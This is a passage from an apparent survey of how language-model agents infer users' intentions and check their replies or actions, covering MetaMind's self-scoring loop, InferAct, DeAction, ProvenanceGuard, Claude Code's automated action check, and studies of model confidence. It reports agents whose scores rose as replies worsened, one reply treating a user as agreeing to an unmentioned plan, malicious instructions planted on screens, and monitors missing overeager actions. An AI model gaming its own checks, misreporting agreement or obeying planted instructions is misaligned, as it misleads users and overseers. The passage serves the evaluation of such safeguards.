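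The conversation about morning runs shows how easily this happens. The rules there include offering a solution of ten minutes or less and stressing quick benefits, which are instructions for the reply. The resulting hypothesis is that the friend considers exercise unrealistic in the mornings because they think of it as long sessions. The friend had said only that there was no time. The hypothesis turns this lack of time into a misconception that a ten-minute jog would correct. The "Moral Agent" also does not always produce moral rules. In the quarrel between the analysts, its rules included seeding doubt about the user's figures and keeping up an aggressive posture.

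Some evidence supports the step. Removing it lowered scores by 3.8 points on the social tasks in ToMBench and by 5.5 on recognising a faux pas. But a faux pas is a breach of a norm, so a system does well on that task by noticing breaches rather than explaining them away. GPT-4 judged 92% of 500 rewritten hypotheses to be logically sound and clearer than before, and human experts put the accuracy of a subset of 120 at 95%. These reviewers could judge only whether a hypothesis was sensible, since only the speaker can confirm that it is right.

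*OnlineMate* (Gao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) adapts MetaMind for online courses, using language models to play a teacher and several classmates. Each agent keeps MetaMind's stages and also estimates the student's level of thinking on Bloom's taxonomy, a six-step scale from remembering to creating. It rewrites its hypotheses using rules based on the course and the character it plays, then selects among them by plausibility. If a student seems to want to play a game in class, an agent playing the teacher reinterprets this as an application of the material, while an agent playing a classmate takes it as a playful remark.

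What the student wanted did not depend on which agent was listening. If two agents hear the same words and infer different intents because their roles differ, they are choosing replies that suit their roles and recording them as facts about the student. The agents could agree that she wants to play a game and still reply differently.

Gao and colleagues evaluated the system with simulated students in 20 classroom sessions. The students' comments averaged 5.20 for level of thinking, against 4.10 with ordinary role-playing models, and experts rated the discussions 2.47 out of 3, against 2.05. None of the comparisons removed only the rewriting step. A simulated student also cannot object that she did want to play a game unless that wish was written into her character.

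### Adapting to the person

For cultural rules, MetaMind uses a prompt to have the model reinterpret hypotheses using Hofstede's dimensions. These are scales, such as individualism, on which the social psychologist Geert Hofstede scored countries. A country's average score is weak evidence about one person in it, and even weaker evidence about someone who grew up in two countries.

Dai, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Box Me In*, use the same scales more cautiously, in a system called DyCAC. It never settles on one culture for a speaker. At each turn it keeps a small set of country profiles and gives profile $i$ a weight

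$$q_i = \frac{\pi_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_j \pi_j\,\ell_j},$$

where $\ell_i$ is the model's estimate of how well the latest utterance fits the profile, and $\pi_i$ is how probable the profile was given the earlier turns and other cues. It drops profiles with low weights, brings in new ones, and averages those that remain. It then blends this average with a style that it reads directly from the speaker's own words. If the profiles average 69 out of 100 for individualism but the speaker's own style suggests 40, an equal blend gives 54.5.

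In one example, two prisoners are deciding whether to betray each other. The speaker first stresses that one of them could go free, and DyCAC gives more weight to individualist country profiles, such as that of the United States. A few turns later the speaker talks about cooperation, and the weights shift towards collectivist profiles. The speaker's culture hasn't changed during the conversation, so the profiles are serving to describe how the speaker is talking at the moment. This is a more defensible use of them than predicting what a person from a given country must mean.

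Dai and colleagues compared the blend with a version that kept only the most heavily weighted profile. On CEDAR, a test of culture-specific emotional reactions in seven languages, the blend scored 0.5 to 2.6 points higher, depending on the model and the type of question. The blend also includes the observed style, so the comparison does not isolate the benefit of keeping several profiles. CEDAR also does not test adaptation to individuals, because its answers reflect what is typical for speakers of a language.

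SOTOPIA comes closer because two language models play characters with private goals and a judge model scores their conversation. With a small Qwen model, DyCAC scored 3.80 overall, compared with 3.61 without its cultural step and 3.56 for the base model. MetaMind, which Dai and colleagues ran for comparison, scored 3.72, but its lead over the base model shrank to 0.03 with a larger Gemma model. Dai and colleagues acknowledge that country-level scores miss subcultures. Such scores also miss differences between individuals.

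### Reasoning backwards from behaviour

MetaMind has a model estimate the probability of a whole hypothesis at once. *AutoToM* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2025), by a different group, breaks the judgement into parts, which a program then combines. It automates Bayesian inverse planning, which starts from a model of how people act given what they want and believe, and works backwards from an action to the mental state behind it.

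A language model first extracts what can be observed, such as actions and remarks. It proposes which hidden variables matter, such as a goal or a belief, and suggests a few possible values for each. The program discards values that look very unlikely. The language model then estimates each local probability, for instance how likely a person with a certain goal and belief would be to take the action observed. The program multiplies these estimates and sums over the variables that the question does not concern:

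$$P(v \mid X) \propto \sum_{V'} P(v, V', X),$$

where $v$ is the mental state in question, $V'$ stands for the other hidden variables and $X$ for the observations.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that the man in the cold room wants either to get warm quickly (prior probability 0.8) or to keep his bill down (0.2). He would say "It's cold in here" with probability 0.5 under the first goal and 0.4 under the second. Multiplying gives 0.40 and 0.08, so the chance that he wants warmth is 83%. But he had earlier set the thermostat to 17, which he would do with probability 0.1 if he wanted warmth and 0.7 if he wanted to save money. Multiplying by these gives 0.040 and 0.056, so saving money is now the more likely goal, at 58%.

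This has two advantages over MetaMind's score. It keeps the frequency of each goal in the calculation, so a rare goal needs strong evidence to be chosen. It also lets someone who disagrees with the answer find and dispute the estimate that produced it, such as the 0.1 for the thermostat.

Whether AutoToM would look at the thermostat at all depends on how confident it is without it. It begins with the latest moment and a small model, and it measures the usefulness of a model $M$ for a question $q$ as

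$$U(M,q) = -H\big(P(q\mid X)\big) - \alpha\,|M|,$$

where $H$ is entropy, a measure of how uncertain the answer is, $|M|$ is the number of hidden variables and $\alpha$ sets the cost of each. If adding a variable raises $U$, AutoToM adds it. If $U$ is still under a threshold, it takes in an earlier moment and tries again. Otherwise it stops and gives the most probable answer.

With the remark alone, the entropy in the example is 0.45. If the threshold is −0.5 and the penalty per variable is tiny, AutoToM stops there and concludes that the man wants warmth. Adding the thermostat would have raised the entropy to 0.68, because the better-informed answer is less certain. Like Soar with its impasses, AutoToM thinks further only when it is uncertain, so a confident mistake goes unchecked. An incomplete list of hypotheses has the same effect. If the language model had never suggested saving money,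 warmth would have had a probability of 100% and an entropy of zero, the best possible score.

How much this matters depends on how often the method is confident and wrong. The conference version of *AutoToM* (2025) reports that the method outperforms earlier methods and large reasoning models on five benchmarks, and that it can produce confidence estimates similar to people's. That is encouraging for a stopping rule that relies on confidence. The method also assumes that people act sensibly on their goals, which works better for someone searching a kitchen than for someone who says "I'm fine" while visibly upset.

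### Keeping several readings alive

AutoToM computes a probability for every hypothesis on its list, and MetaMind generates up to six hypotheses, but both end by selecting only one. This can discard information an agent needs to choose the best action. Suppose the man wants heat with probability 0.55 and savings with probability 0.45. Turning up the thermostat is worth 1 if he wants heat and 0 if he wants savings, so its expected value is 0.55. Bringing him a blanket and closing the curtains is worth 0.8 either way, which makes it the better choice. But an agent that has already settled on "he wants heat" will rate the thermostat higher.

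An agent can also stay committed to one reading across turns. The simplified MetaMind used as a baseline in *User-Aware Active Knowledge Acquisition for Emotional Support Dialogue* (2026) takes the previous turn's final hypothesis and changes it as little as possible.

Gena (2026), in *Mind Modeling*, proposes that an agent maintain competing hypotheses about the user's mind, attach a confidence value to each, and revise them as evidence accumulates. Preferences and habits count as evidence for those hypotheses and are no longer the main content of the user model. In Gena's example, a robot is helping an elderly person who hesitates during a routine check-in and does not mention the day's medication. The person may believe they have already taken it, may have forgotten or be unsure, or may be avoiding the subject. A conventional profile might record "poor at taking medication", but Gena's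 robot keeps all three explanations and tentatively asks whether the person has taken it.

The proposal includes no experiment, and Gena warns that such a system may read too much into people or become overconfident about feelings they never expressed. The suggested remedies are cautious updating, openness about what the system has inferred, and a way for users to contest it. Keeping hypotheses separate is also useful only if the agent looks for evidence that distinguishes them. A plain "yes" to the robot's question fits equally well with someone who has taken the pills, someone who wrongly believes they have, or someone who wants the robot to drop the subject.

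## Checking a draft reply against the inferred intent

After MetaMind selects a hypothesis, its third agent writes a reply, scores it, and rewrites it if the score is too low. In Nelson and Narens's terms, scoring is monitoring and rewriting is control, so the word "metacognitive" fits this self-check better than it fits MetaMind's other two stages.

### How MetaMind scores a reply

Once the agent has written a reply, a second prompt has the model grade it on four scales from 0 to 1, and Zhang and colleagues combine the grades into one score:

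$$U = \beta\cdot\text{Empathy} + (1-\beta)\cdot\text{Coherence},$$

$$\text{Empathy} = 0.4A_1 + 0.6A_2, \qquad \text{Coherence} = 0.5B_1 + 0.5B_2 .$$

$A_1$ measures how well the reply's emotional tone fits the user's. $A_2$ covers signs of perspective-taking, such as the words "I understand", and whether the reply respects the preferences in memory. $B_1$ measures how well the reply follows from the conversation, and $B_2$ measures how well it agrees with the selected hypothesis.

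A score below 0.9 triggers a revision. The loop ends when a reply reaches 0.9 or after three revisions, so the agent apparently sends the third revision even if it scores below 0.9.

In the experiments $\beta$ is 0.8. Multiplying out gives

$$U = 0.32A_1 + 0.48A_2 + 0.10B_1 + 0.10B_2 .$$

Agreement with the hypothesis therefore makes up a tenth of the score, so a reply with no agreement but full marks on everything else gets 0.90 and passes.

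Suppose MetaMind has correctly worked out that the man in the cold room wants to save money, and it drafts a reply saying that it understands how miserable a cold house is and has turned the heating up to 22. With invented grades of 0.95 for tone, 1.0 for perspective-taking, 1.0 for continuity and 0.3 for agreement with the hypothesis, empathy is 0.98, coherence is 0.65, and

$$U = 0.8\times0.98 + 0.2\times0.65 \approx 0.91 .$$

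This draft passes. A plainer one that tells him to draw the curtains and shut the doors of unused rooms would be more useful to him, but it might get only 0.7 on both empathy scales. Even with full marks for coherence, it would then score 0.76 overall and go back for revision.

The revision instructions strengthen this bias by having the model add more perspective-taking phrases, references to earlier conversation such as "As we discussed", and reminders such as "Knowing you prefer". The grading prompt checks for several of these, so a revision can raise the score without making the reply more useful.

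Zhang and colleagues chose $\beta$ and the number of hypotheses in the same search on ToMBench. ToMBench is a multiple-choice test in which nobody reads a reply, so it is hard to see how accuracy on it could indicate how much sympathy a person wants in a conversation.

### Drafts the user never sees

In one published conversation, the system plays someone who is struggling with bills. The user, a friend, has noticed the stress and offers money without conditions. In its first draft, the system thanks the friend, says things are okay for now and changes the subject to the friend's work. That draft scores 0.82. In the second, which scores 0.84, it admits that things are tough and suggests coffee next week. In the third, it declines the money but asks the friend to help brainstorm budget ideas. This draft scores 0.92, and the system sends it.

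The third draft seems the best. Zhang and colleagues reasonably argue that the first would have kept the friend at a distance and that the second was too vague. But each revision began with new hypotheses and rules, even though the friend had said nothing since the offer. By the third round, the system was citing a "persistent offer" as evidence that the friend needed acknowledgment, but the friend had made the offer only once. The system seems to have treated the unsent drafts as if the friend had heard them and kept offering.

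The hypothesis also became more like the reply. In the first round, the hypothesis was that the friend wanted to help without hurting anyone's pride. In the third, it was that the friend wanted acknowledgment and "a solution that respects pride", which nearly describes the draft that followed. The three drafts were therefore scored against different standards. The system also applied its threshold inconsistently. In the conversation about morning runs, it sent its first draft with a score of 0.84, but here it revised the second draft, which had the same score.

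This goes badly in another conversation, where Alex asks a roommate, Jamie, played by the system, whether they should renew their lease. In the first draft, Jamie is positive about renewing, mentions trouble over dishes and noise that Alex never brought up, and asks for Alex's main concerns. The draft scores 0.86. The system then updates its memory as if a discussion had taken place and drafts a proposal for a chore schedule and quiet hours (0.88). In the last draft, Jamie calls this a great plan and is glad that the two of them agree (0.93). Alex receives only this last draft, which treats Alex as having agreed to a plan that was never mentioned in the conversation.

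Zhang and colleagues class this as a failure and attribute it to the memory update. The scores are just as troubling, because they rose as the replies got worse. The check also discarded a question whose answer would have been real evidence about what Alex wanted.

The quarrel between the two analysts followed the same pattern. The first insult scored 0.84 and a sharper one scored 0.93, which Zhang and colleagues attributed to "narrow alignment with aggression and topicality". Both failures ended with higher scores than the successful reply to the friend.

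### What happens without the check

Zhang and colleagues removed each component of MetaMind in turn and ran three kinds of test. The first consists of eight multiple-choice social tasks from ToMBench. The second, STSS, gives agents social goals in a simulated town and scores them on objective measures such as how many guests turn up. The third is SOTOPIA, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Version | Social tasks (%) | STSS (%) | SOTOPIA |
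|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 71.5 | 39.4 | 3.31 |
| Full MetaMind | 80.5 | 73.9 | 4.10 |
| Without structured hypotheses | 77.9 | 68.3 | 3.60 |
| Without norm-based rewriting | 76.7 | 70.5 | 3.90 |
| Without the reply check | 79.1 | 57.8 | 3.70 |
| Without memory | 75.4 | 63.9 | 3.80 |

Removing the reply check lowers the overall score on the multiple-choice tasks by only 1.4 points, and the scores on individual tasks by 0.6 to 2.4 points. This is unsurprising, since there is little to redraft when the reply is just a chosen option. On STSS, removing the check lowers the score by 16.1 points, more than removing any other component does. On both STSS and SOTOPIA, the loss is about half of MetaMind's lead over GPT-4 alone.

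The STSS results break down as follows:

| Version | Conversation | Public activity | Appointment | Inviting companions | Online activity | Asking for help |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 alone | 48.6 | 59.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 63.4 | 61.5 |
| Full MetaMind | 80.8 | 81.9 | 65.0 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 73.0 |
| Without the reply check | 58.7 | 67.2 | 54.2 | 43.2 | 61.9 | 61.7 |

The largest fall is 23.9 points, for inviting companions. For online activity and asking for help, MetaMind without the check does about as well as GPT-4 alone, so the hypotheses and norms added almost nothing there by themselves. Across all 30 episodes, a fall of 16.1 points is equivalent to about five episodes going from complete success to complete failure, which is probably more than luck. Each column covers only five episodes, so the individual columns are noisy.

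It is much less clear that scoring the reply causes the gain. The version without the check sends its first draft, but the full version can make up to three more attempts, each with new hypotheses and new rules. A later attempt could be better even if the scores were meaningless.

A suitable control would write as many drafts per turn as the full system does, but without using the score. It would follow a general instruction to improve the last draft, then send the final one. If this version also reached about 74% on STSS, the extra attempts would explain the gain, but if it stayed near 58%, the scoring would explain it. A second control could drop only $B_2$, the agreement with the hypothesis, from the score. $B_2$ has a weight of only 0.1, so dropping it may well make little difference. Zhang and colleagues report neither comparison.

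Even a clean result would not show whether a reply matches the user's intent. In STSS and SOTOPIA the agent has its own goal, such as getting people to come to an event, so the tests measure whether its messages serve a known goal. Zhang and colleagues also had experts rank replies to 120 social cases without knowing which system wrote them, and MetaMind's came first in 67.5% of cases, ahead of GPT-4.5 and DeepSeek-R1. But the experts were not the people who had asked for help, and they ranked the replies on clarity, depth and scientific rigor.

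### Why a wrong hypothesis passes

No term in $U$ measures whether the hypothesis matches the user's intent. Suppose one copy of MetaMind infers that the man in the cold room wants more heat, and another infers that he wants to save money. Each can produce a kind reply that fits its own hypothesis perfectly, and both replies might score 0.95.

The check does use some evidence about the user, because the model also sees his words and the memory when it grades the reply. If the memory records that he set the thermostat to 17 himself, the model could mark down a reply about more heat for ignoring a preference. But the same model had the same memory when it selected the hypothesis, so it would have to notice something it missed the first time.

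Each round of revision writes new hypotheses, so a revision can also replace the hypothesis about the user's intent. However, the system revises only when the reply is poor, regardless of any evidence against the hypothesis. If a reply based on a wrong hypothesis is well written, it passes on the first round and the system never reconsiders the hypothesis.

### InferAct: from the actions back to the request

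A check can avoid this circle by comparing the agent's work with something that existed before the agent's interpretation, most obviously the user's request. InferAct, a system presented in *Preemptive Detection and Correction of Misaligned Actions in LLM Agents* (Fang, Zhu and Gurevych, 2024), infers from an agent's actions the task it appears to be doing and compares that task with the user's request.

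InferAct runs only when the agent is about to take an action from a list of critical ones, such as clicking "Buy Now". First, a language model infers what task the agent is carrying out from the agent's actions and their results, without access to the user's request. Then the model receives the request and judges whether completing the inferred task would fulfil it. If not, InferAct alerts the user, who makes the final decision and can give the agent feedback.

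In one case, a customer wanted blackout shades measuring 66 by 66 inches, but the agent had selected custom-sized ones. InferAct inferred from the agent's actions that the task was to buy custom-sized shades, compared this with the request and caught the mistake, which the other methods in the comparison missed. Hiding the request while the model infers the task matters because a model that knows what the customer asked for can easily interpret the actions as an attempt to supply it.

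Critical actions can come in the middle of a task, as when a household robot has to heat an apple before putting it in the fridge. So if the inferred task does not fulfil the request, InferAct also checks whether the agent is making correct progress towards fulfilling it.

Fang and colleagues tested InferAct on online shopping, question answering and simulated housework, with GPT-4-Turbo as the agent and three models as detectors. They measured performance with macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that averages how well a detector handles wrong and right actions. InferAct scored highest in eight of the nine combinations of task and detector. With Llama-3-70B on the shopping tasks, InferAct scored 0.62, compared with 0.29 for simply asking the model whether the agent's work was correct.

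With GPT-4-Turbo as the detector, its alerts were right only slightly more often than if it had flagged every purchase. The published figures imply that about 71% of flagged purchases were wrong, compared with 67% of all completed purchases (182 of 272).

They also measured whether the alerts helped the agent succeed. GPT-4-Turbo, with access to the correct answer, played the user and wrote feedback on flagged attempts. It could review at most about half of the tasks in each round, and false alarms used up the allowance first. After three rounds, the agent's success rates were:

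| Which attempts the simulated user reviewed | Shopping (%) | Questions (%) | Housework (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (first attempt) | 30.0 | 57.3 | 64.9 |
| Those flagged by a direct prompt | 37.3 | 66.7 | 79.9 |
| Those flagged by InferAct | 47.7 | 70.7 | 85.1 |
| All | 57.0 | 80.6 | 87.3 |

The improvement comes from feedback by someone who knows the answer, while InferAct directs that person's limited attention. When three people later took over the user's role on 100 shopping tasks, success rose from 33% to about 50% with the better version of InferAct. A much simpler method, which flags attempts when the model's probabilities show uncertainty, reached 47%.

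### What a comparison with the request can miss

Fang and colleagues assume that requests are unambiguous and leave ambiguous ones to other research. The assumption matters because the second step tests entailment in one direction only. If the request is for a vanity bench, buying a grey one with metal legs fulfils it, so InferAct accepts the extra details. That is sensible when the customer has no color preference.

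When a request is underspecified, though, the extra details are the agent's guesses. The bank customer asked a chatbot to pay the rent, and the money left the checking account immediately. The inferred task would be something like "pay the rent today from the checking account". Completing that task fulfils "pay the rent", so InferAct would not flag it. In Sikes and Sreedharan's notation, InferAct tests whether the actions achieve the stated goal $G^H$, but the overdraft fees arose because $G^H$ differed from the true goal $G^*$.

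InferAct still improves on MetaMind's check because it can detect when an agent has misread the user's words, though not when the agent has wrongly filled in what the user left out.

### Later checks before an action

In a more recent test, InferAct's F1 score was only slightly better than that of flagging every action. *When Actions Go Off-Task* (Ning, Jones and colleagues, 2026) tested it with models from 2025 on 2,264 actions by agents that operate a computer through its screen. Human annotators had marked 1,000 of these actions as misaligned. Between 47% and 56% of InferAct's alerts were correct, depending on the model. Its F1 score, which combines the share of alerts that are correct with the share of misaligned actions caught, was between 62 and 65 out of 100, compared with 61 for flagging every action.

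The test differed somewhat from what InferAct was built for. Many of the actions were single clicks in the middle of a task, which give little information about what the task is, and 562 of the misaligned actions followed malicious instructions planted on the screen.

Ning and colleagues' own system, DeAction, scored between 71 and 83. It first uses a quick prompt to approve actions that plainly serve the request. For the rest, a longer prompt has the model look for planted instructions, explain what each action does, predict its outcome and judge whether that outcome fits the request. If the outcome does not fit, the agent gets the explanation and proposes another action.

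A comparison of InferAct and DeAction on ordinary computer tasks bears on MetaMind's ablation. Both used the same model and allowed up to three corrections. The agent succeeded on 39.0% of tasks with no check, 36.5% with InferAct and 39.6% with DeAction. The no-check figure comes from a public leaderboard, so the small gain with DeAction means little. But the chance to try again clearly did not guarantee improvement here, and frequent false alarms probably did harm. This makes it somewhat less likely that extra attempts alone produced MetaMind's 16-point gain, although redrafting a message is different from redoing a click.

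*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) presents ProvenanceGuard, a system for agents that send emails, move money or edit files. Before such an action, ProvenanceGuard checks that the tool suits the task and that values such as an amount or a recipient can be traced to the request or to earlier results. It then checks for missing information by asking a language model whether the request allows more than one reasonable action. The model does not see the agent's proposed action, so it is less likely to justify that action. If the model finds more than one reasonable action, ProvenanceGuard blocks the proposed one, and the agent can ask the user.

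The baseline was a single prompt that asks a model whether the action is misaligned. On 148 cases with misaligned actions, mostly from underspecified requests, the prompt missed 44.3% on average over 11 models, and ProvenanceGuard missed 2.1%. On 62 office tasks with a broader mix of errors, the prompt missed 32.4% and ProvenanceGuard missed 18.7%. ProvenanceGuard had a higher false alarm rate than the prompt (14.5% versus 10.9%) on requests where the agent had acted properly, but there were only 34 of these, too few to tell whether the difference is real. On 326 successful office tasks, its interruption rate was 13.0%, compared with 31.2% for the prompt.

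This kind of check could have kept the man's gas bill from rising after he said "It's cold in here". Turning up the thermostat and suggesting cheaper ways to keep warm are both reasonable responses, so the agent should stop and ask. Whether it would ask depends on how it has described its plan, because the formal definition only counts alternative actions that serve the same subtask as the proposed one. Several actions fit the plan "respond to the cold", but only one fits "raise the temperature to 22", so under that plan the action passes the check. She and colleagues acknowledge that an action can fit a plan that is itself wrong. They also exclude free text from the tracing step, so ProvenanceGuard would check the recipient of an email but not the message, which MetaMind does check.

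*Look Before You Leap* (2026), by contrast, leaves out intent and describes a check by ordinary program code, which tests, for example, whether a command is well formed and whether its options exist. The check fixes the intended effect before anything runs, which prevents the kind of drift seen in MetaMind's third hypothesis about the friend. The argument for checking first is that a user can recover from a needless refusal but perhaps not from a wrong action. The same argument favors asking the user to approve everything, which some products did.

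Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask for approval by default before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying attention to what they approve. In August 2026 the company announced that an automated check would replace these requests by default on most plans. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that the check caught more dangerous commands in testing than manual review did, and its *Running auto mode in production* reports that Claude now works nine times longer between interruptions.

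The blog gu-log (2026) reports error rates that Anthropic measured in March. The full check wrongly blocked 0.4% of 10,000 real actions and missed 17% (about nine) of 52 real cases in which the agent had been overeager. The first stage alone wrongly blocked 8.5% of ordinary actions and missed 6.6% of the overeager cases, so adding the second stage reduced wrongful blocks but increased misses.

These results weaken the case for treating a click on "approve" as good evidence of what a user wants. However, they concern dangerous actions, and the default rules gu-log lists cover things like destroying data or weakening security. A safe action, such as turning up the man's thermostat, can still be unwanted.

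## How well models judge their own inferences

Any self-check, including the one MetaMind runs on its drafts, depends on the model's ability to tell its good inferences from its bad ones. The check adds nothing if the model assigns both the same confidence.

A model's ability to judge its own inferences has two parts, calibration and discrimination. A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches its accuracy, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are right. It discriminates if its stated confidence is higher for right answers than for wrong ones.

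Suppose two models each guess what ten users want, and each guesses right for six of them. The first model assigns 60% confidence to every guess. It is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't show which four guesses are wrong. The second assigns 99% to its six right guesses and 90% to its four wrong ones. It is badly overconfident, averaging about 95% confidence, but it discriminates perfectly between right and wrong guesses. An agent that asked the user whenever this model's confidence fell below 95% would catch all four mistakes without questioning the other six users.

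A self-check therefore needs discrimination more than calibration. A designer can correct for overconfidence by raising the threshold, given enough guesses already marked right or wrong to choose the new value. No threshold can help with the first model. A threshold chosen without marked guesses can also fail with the second model, because all ten of its guesses would pass MetaMind's threshold of 0.9.

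Researchers usually measure discrimination by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The first model scores 0.5, which is chance level, and the second scores 1. To measure calibration, researchers often group answers by stated confidence and average the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. This calibration error is 0 for the first model and about 0.37 for the second.

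### Predicting success

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked Llama, GPT and Claude models to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python tasks before trying it. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from those they would fail. On 500 longer programming tasks, the researchers asked for a new estimate after every action. The Claude Sonnet models grew more overconfident as they worked, and only four of the ten models tested were significantly better at predicting success or failure at the end than at the start.

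*Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (Kaddour, Patel and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on harder tasks. Each model attempted 100 programming tasks that typically require changes to several files. A separate agent running the same model estimated the chance of success, either from the task alone or after reading the finished patch (the proposed code change).

| Model | Actual success | Predicted from patch | AUROC from task alone | AUROC from patch |
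|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

Reading the patch did not help any of the models discriminate, and may have made them slightly worse. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a finished patch sways the reviewer because it looks plausible. A fluent reply that fits a wrong hypothesis about a user could have the same effect.

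Prompting the reviewer to look for bugs, instead of asking whether the patch was correct, helped somewhat. In one case, an ordinary reviewer gave a one-line fix an 85% chance of working. The bug-hunting reviewer found that later code would drop the new field and gave the fix a 25% chance, and the patch failed. Across the three models, the share of failing patches rated at least 70% likely to work fell from 72% to 45%. But GPT-5.2-Codex lowered its estimates by about as much for working patches (11 points) as for failing ones (12 points), so its calibration improved but it got no better at telling the two apart. The other two models lowered their estimates more for failing patches, though the samples were too small to rule out chance.

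MetaMind prompts a model to grade how well a reply fits the hypothesis. Prompting it to look for ways the hypothesis could be wrong seems more promising, but with some models this might only make the agent less confident in every hypothesis.

Models discriminate better on shorter questions. Cao, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Know When They Know, but Do Not Act on It*, tested nine models on 100 problems involving text, code and images. Three of them had these results for confidence stated after answering:

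| Model | AUROC | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.745 | 0.112 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.737 | 0.528 |
| Gemma 4 | 0.655 | 0.518 |

Sonnet's and Gemini's confidence scores separated right answers from wrong ones about equally well, but only Sonnet's roughly matched its actual accuracy. Calibration was also easy to improve. When Cao and colleagues fitted a small classifier to each model's confidence before and after answering, Gemma's calibration error fell to 0.044. Its AUROC rose only to 0.699, however, so its confidence was still not a very good guide to which answers were right.

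When models rate their confidence from 0 to 100, more than 78% of the ratings fall on three round numbers, according to work cited in *Do LLMs Know What They Know?* (2026). Liu and colleagues report that a scale of 0 to 20 works better.

Nearly all of these tests use problems with an answer key, and it is uncertain how far the results apply to guesses about people. Liu and colleagues' survey includes one benchmark closer to such guesses, ObjexMT, in which models infer the hidden objective of a conversation and state their confidence in that inference.

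### Reports on internal states

If a model could accurately report how it reached an inference, it might also use that report to judge the inference. Liu and colleagues describe experiments in which researchers insert a pattern representing a concept into a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and test whether the model can detect the pattern. Models sometimes can, but the ability is fragile. In other experiments, models learned from examples to report or shift the strength of particular activation patterns. Models with about 8 billion to 70 billion parameters often did better than chance, but only for a small part of their internal activity.

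Cash and Oppenheimer, also covered in the survey, found that recent models such as GPT-5 can describe how much weight they gave to different factors in a decision about as well as people can, but GPT-4o could not. If an agent accurately reports that it ignored the thermostat setting when it inferred that the man in the cold room wanted more heat, he could point out the mistake. The report would still be evidence only about the agent's reasoning, not about what he wants.

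### Monitoring without control

A model can have a usable signal of its own error and not act on it. In the nine models that Cao and colleagues tested, higher confidence was associated with higher accuracy, but the models did not consistently reason longer when they were less confident.

In *MIRROR*, Wang (2026) tested whether models use a tool or defer, instead of answering by themselves, in subjects they are bad at. Wang first measured the accuracy of 16 models in eight subject areas and classed an area as weak for a model if the model scored below its own median there. Wang then gave the models tasks that combined two areas. If a model answered part of a task in one of its weak areas by itself and got it wrong, Wang counted that as a confident failure.

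| Condition | Confident failures |
|---|---|
| No information about its scores | 60.0% |
| Model sees its own scores | 60.5% |
| Model sees its scores and is told how to act on them | 51.4% |
| An outside program enforces the decision | 14.3% |

The large fall in the last row is partly built into the measure, because a question the program sends elsewhere cannot count as a confident failure, even if the recipient gets it wrong. Wang also estimated that the success rate of the whole system rose from 37.3% to 47.5% when the helper was right only about half the time, a smaller gain but a more meaningful one. The baseline rates Wang lists for individual models average about 66%, not 60%, so the exact figures call for some caution. Upreti, Sypherd and Belle (2026), in *Agentic Cognitive Depth*, interpret these results as monitoring without control and recommend a separate controller above the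 agent's main loop.

Other experiments suggest that models do act on their confidence. Barkan and colleagues offered models a series of nine programming jobs that paid one dollar for success and cost one dollar for failure. The models could decline any job. Each job had a 50% chance of being one they could do. Their choices were roughly rational given their estimates of success, but those estimates were too high. After failing at some jobs, Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half of those offered, and its profits rose. GPT-4.1 barely changed, and its profits stayed near zero. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) similarly found that confidence affects whether models decline to answer factual multiple-choice questions.

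The difference may be partly due to the stakes. The models in the job experiment were told the penalty for failure, while Wang's models were told how to use their scores only in the third condition, where they had fewer failures. An agent replying to "It's cold in here" is usually not told of any penalty for misreading the user, so stating one might help.

Acting on confidence also helps only to the extent that the confidence is accurate. *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) found that a model's stated confidence predicts whether it will commit to an answer better than it predicts whether the answer is right. In such a case, control works, but the confidence it relies on is a poor signal of correctness.

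### A controller that uses confidence

Cao and colleagues built a controller for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The model states its confidence before solving a problem and again afterwards, the second time with a reason. A classifier fitted on the 100 test problems uses both scores to decide whether to stop or try again. On a new attempt, the model is given the earlier answers and the doubts about them, but not the earlier reasoning, which might lead it into the same mistake. If there are several attempts, a final call to a model selects one without using the confidence scores.

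On 1,859 hard questions, accuracy rose from 48.3% to 56.9%, with an average of 2.4 attempts per question. Much of this gain probably came from trying again. Accuracy reached 53.7% when a model produced a final answer from four attempts at each question. In a separate test on 100 questions, a single attempt scored 44.0%, retrying at random with the same number of attempts scored 45.7%, and the full controller scored 47.0%. Differences this small could easily be due to chance.

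The gains were also concentrated in low-confidence questions, where accuracy rose from 16% to 42%. On high-confidence questions, accuracy slipped from 67% to 64%. About a third of the high-confidence answers were wrong, and the controller did not help with them. A high-confidence inference that the man wants more heat would fall in this group.

Confidence scores were much better at identifying hard questions than at ranking answers to the same question. Their standard deviation was 0.27 across questions but typically about 0.05 across attempts at one question. Cao and colleagues therefore hid the scores when selecting the final answer. MetaMind, by contrast, scores successive drafts of the same reply, so a rise from 0.82 to 0.84 may mean little.

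Building such a controller for inferred intents would require a set of guesses that users had already marked right or wrong, but a self-check is supposed to work without evidence from users.

### Whether models can correct themselves

Experiments in 2023 and 2024 often found that models failed to improve their answers by reviewing them without outside feedback, and sometimes made them worse. Simple arithmetic shows how this can happen. Let $a$ be the share of answers that are right at first, $f$ the share of wrong answers that a review fixes, and $b$ the share of right answers that it spoils. Accuracy after the review is

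$$a' = a + (1-a)f - ab,$$

which is an improvement only if

$$\frac{f}{b} > \frac{a}{1-a}.$$

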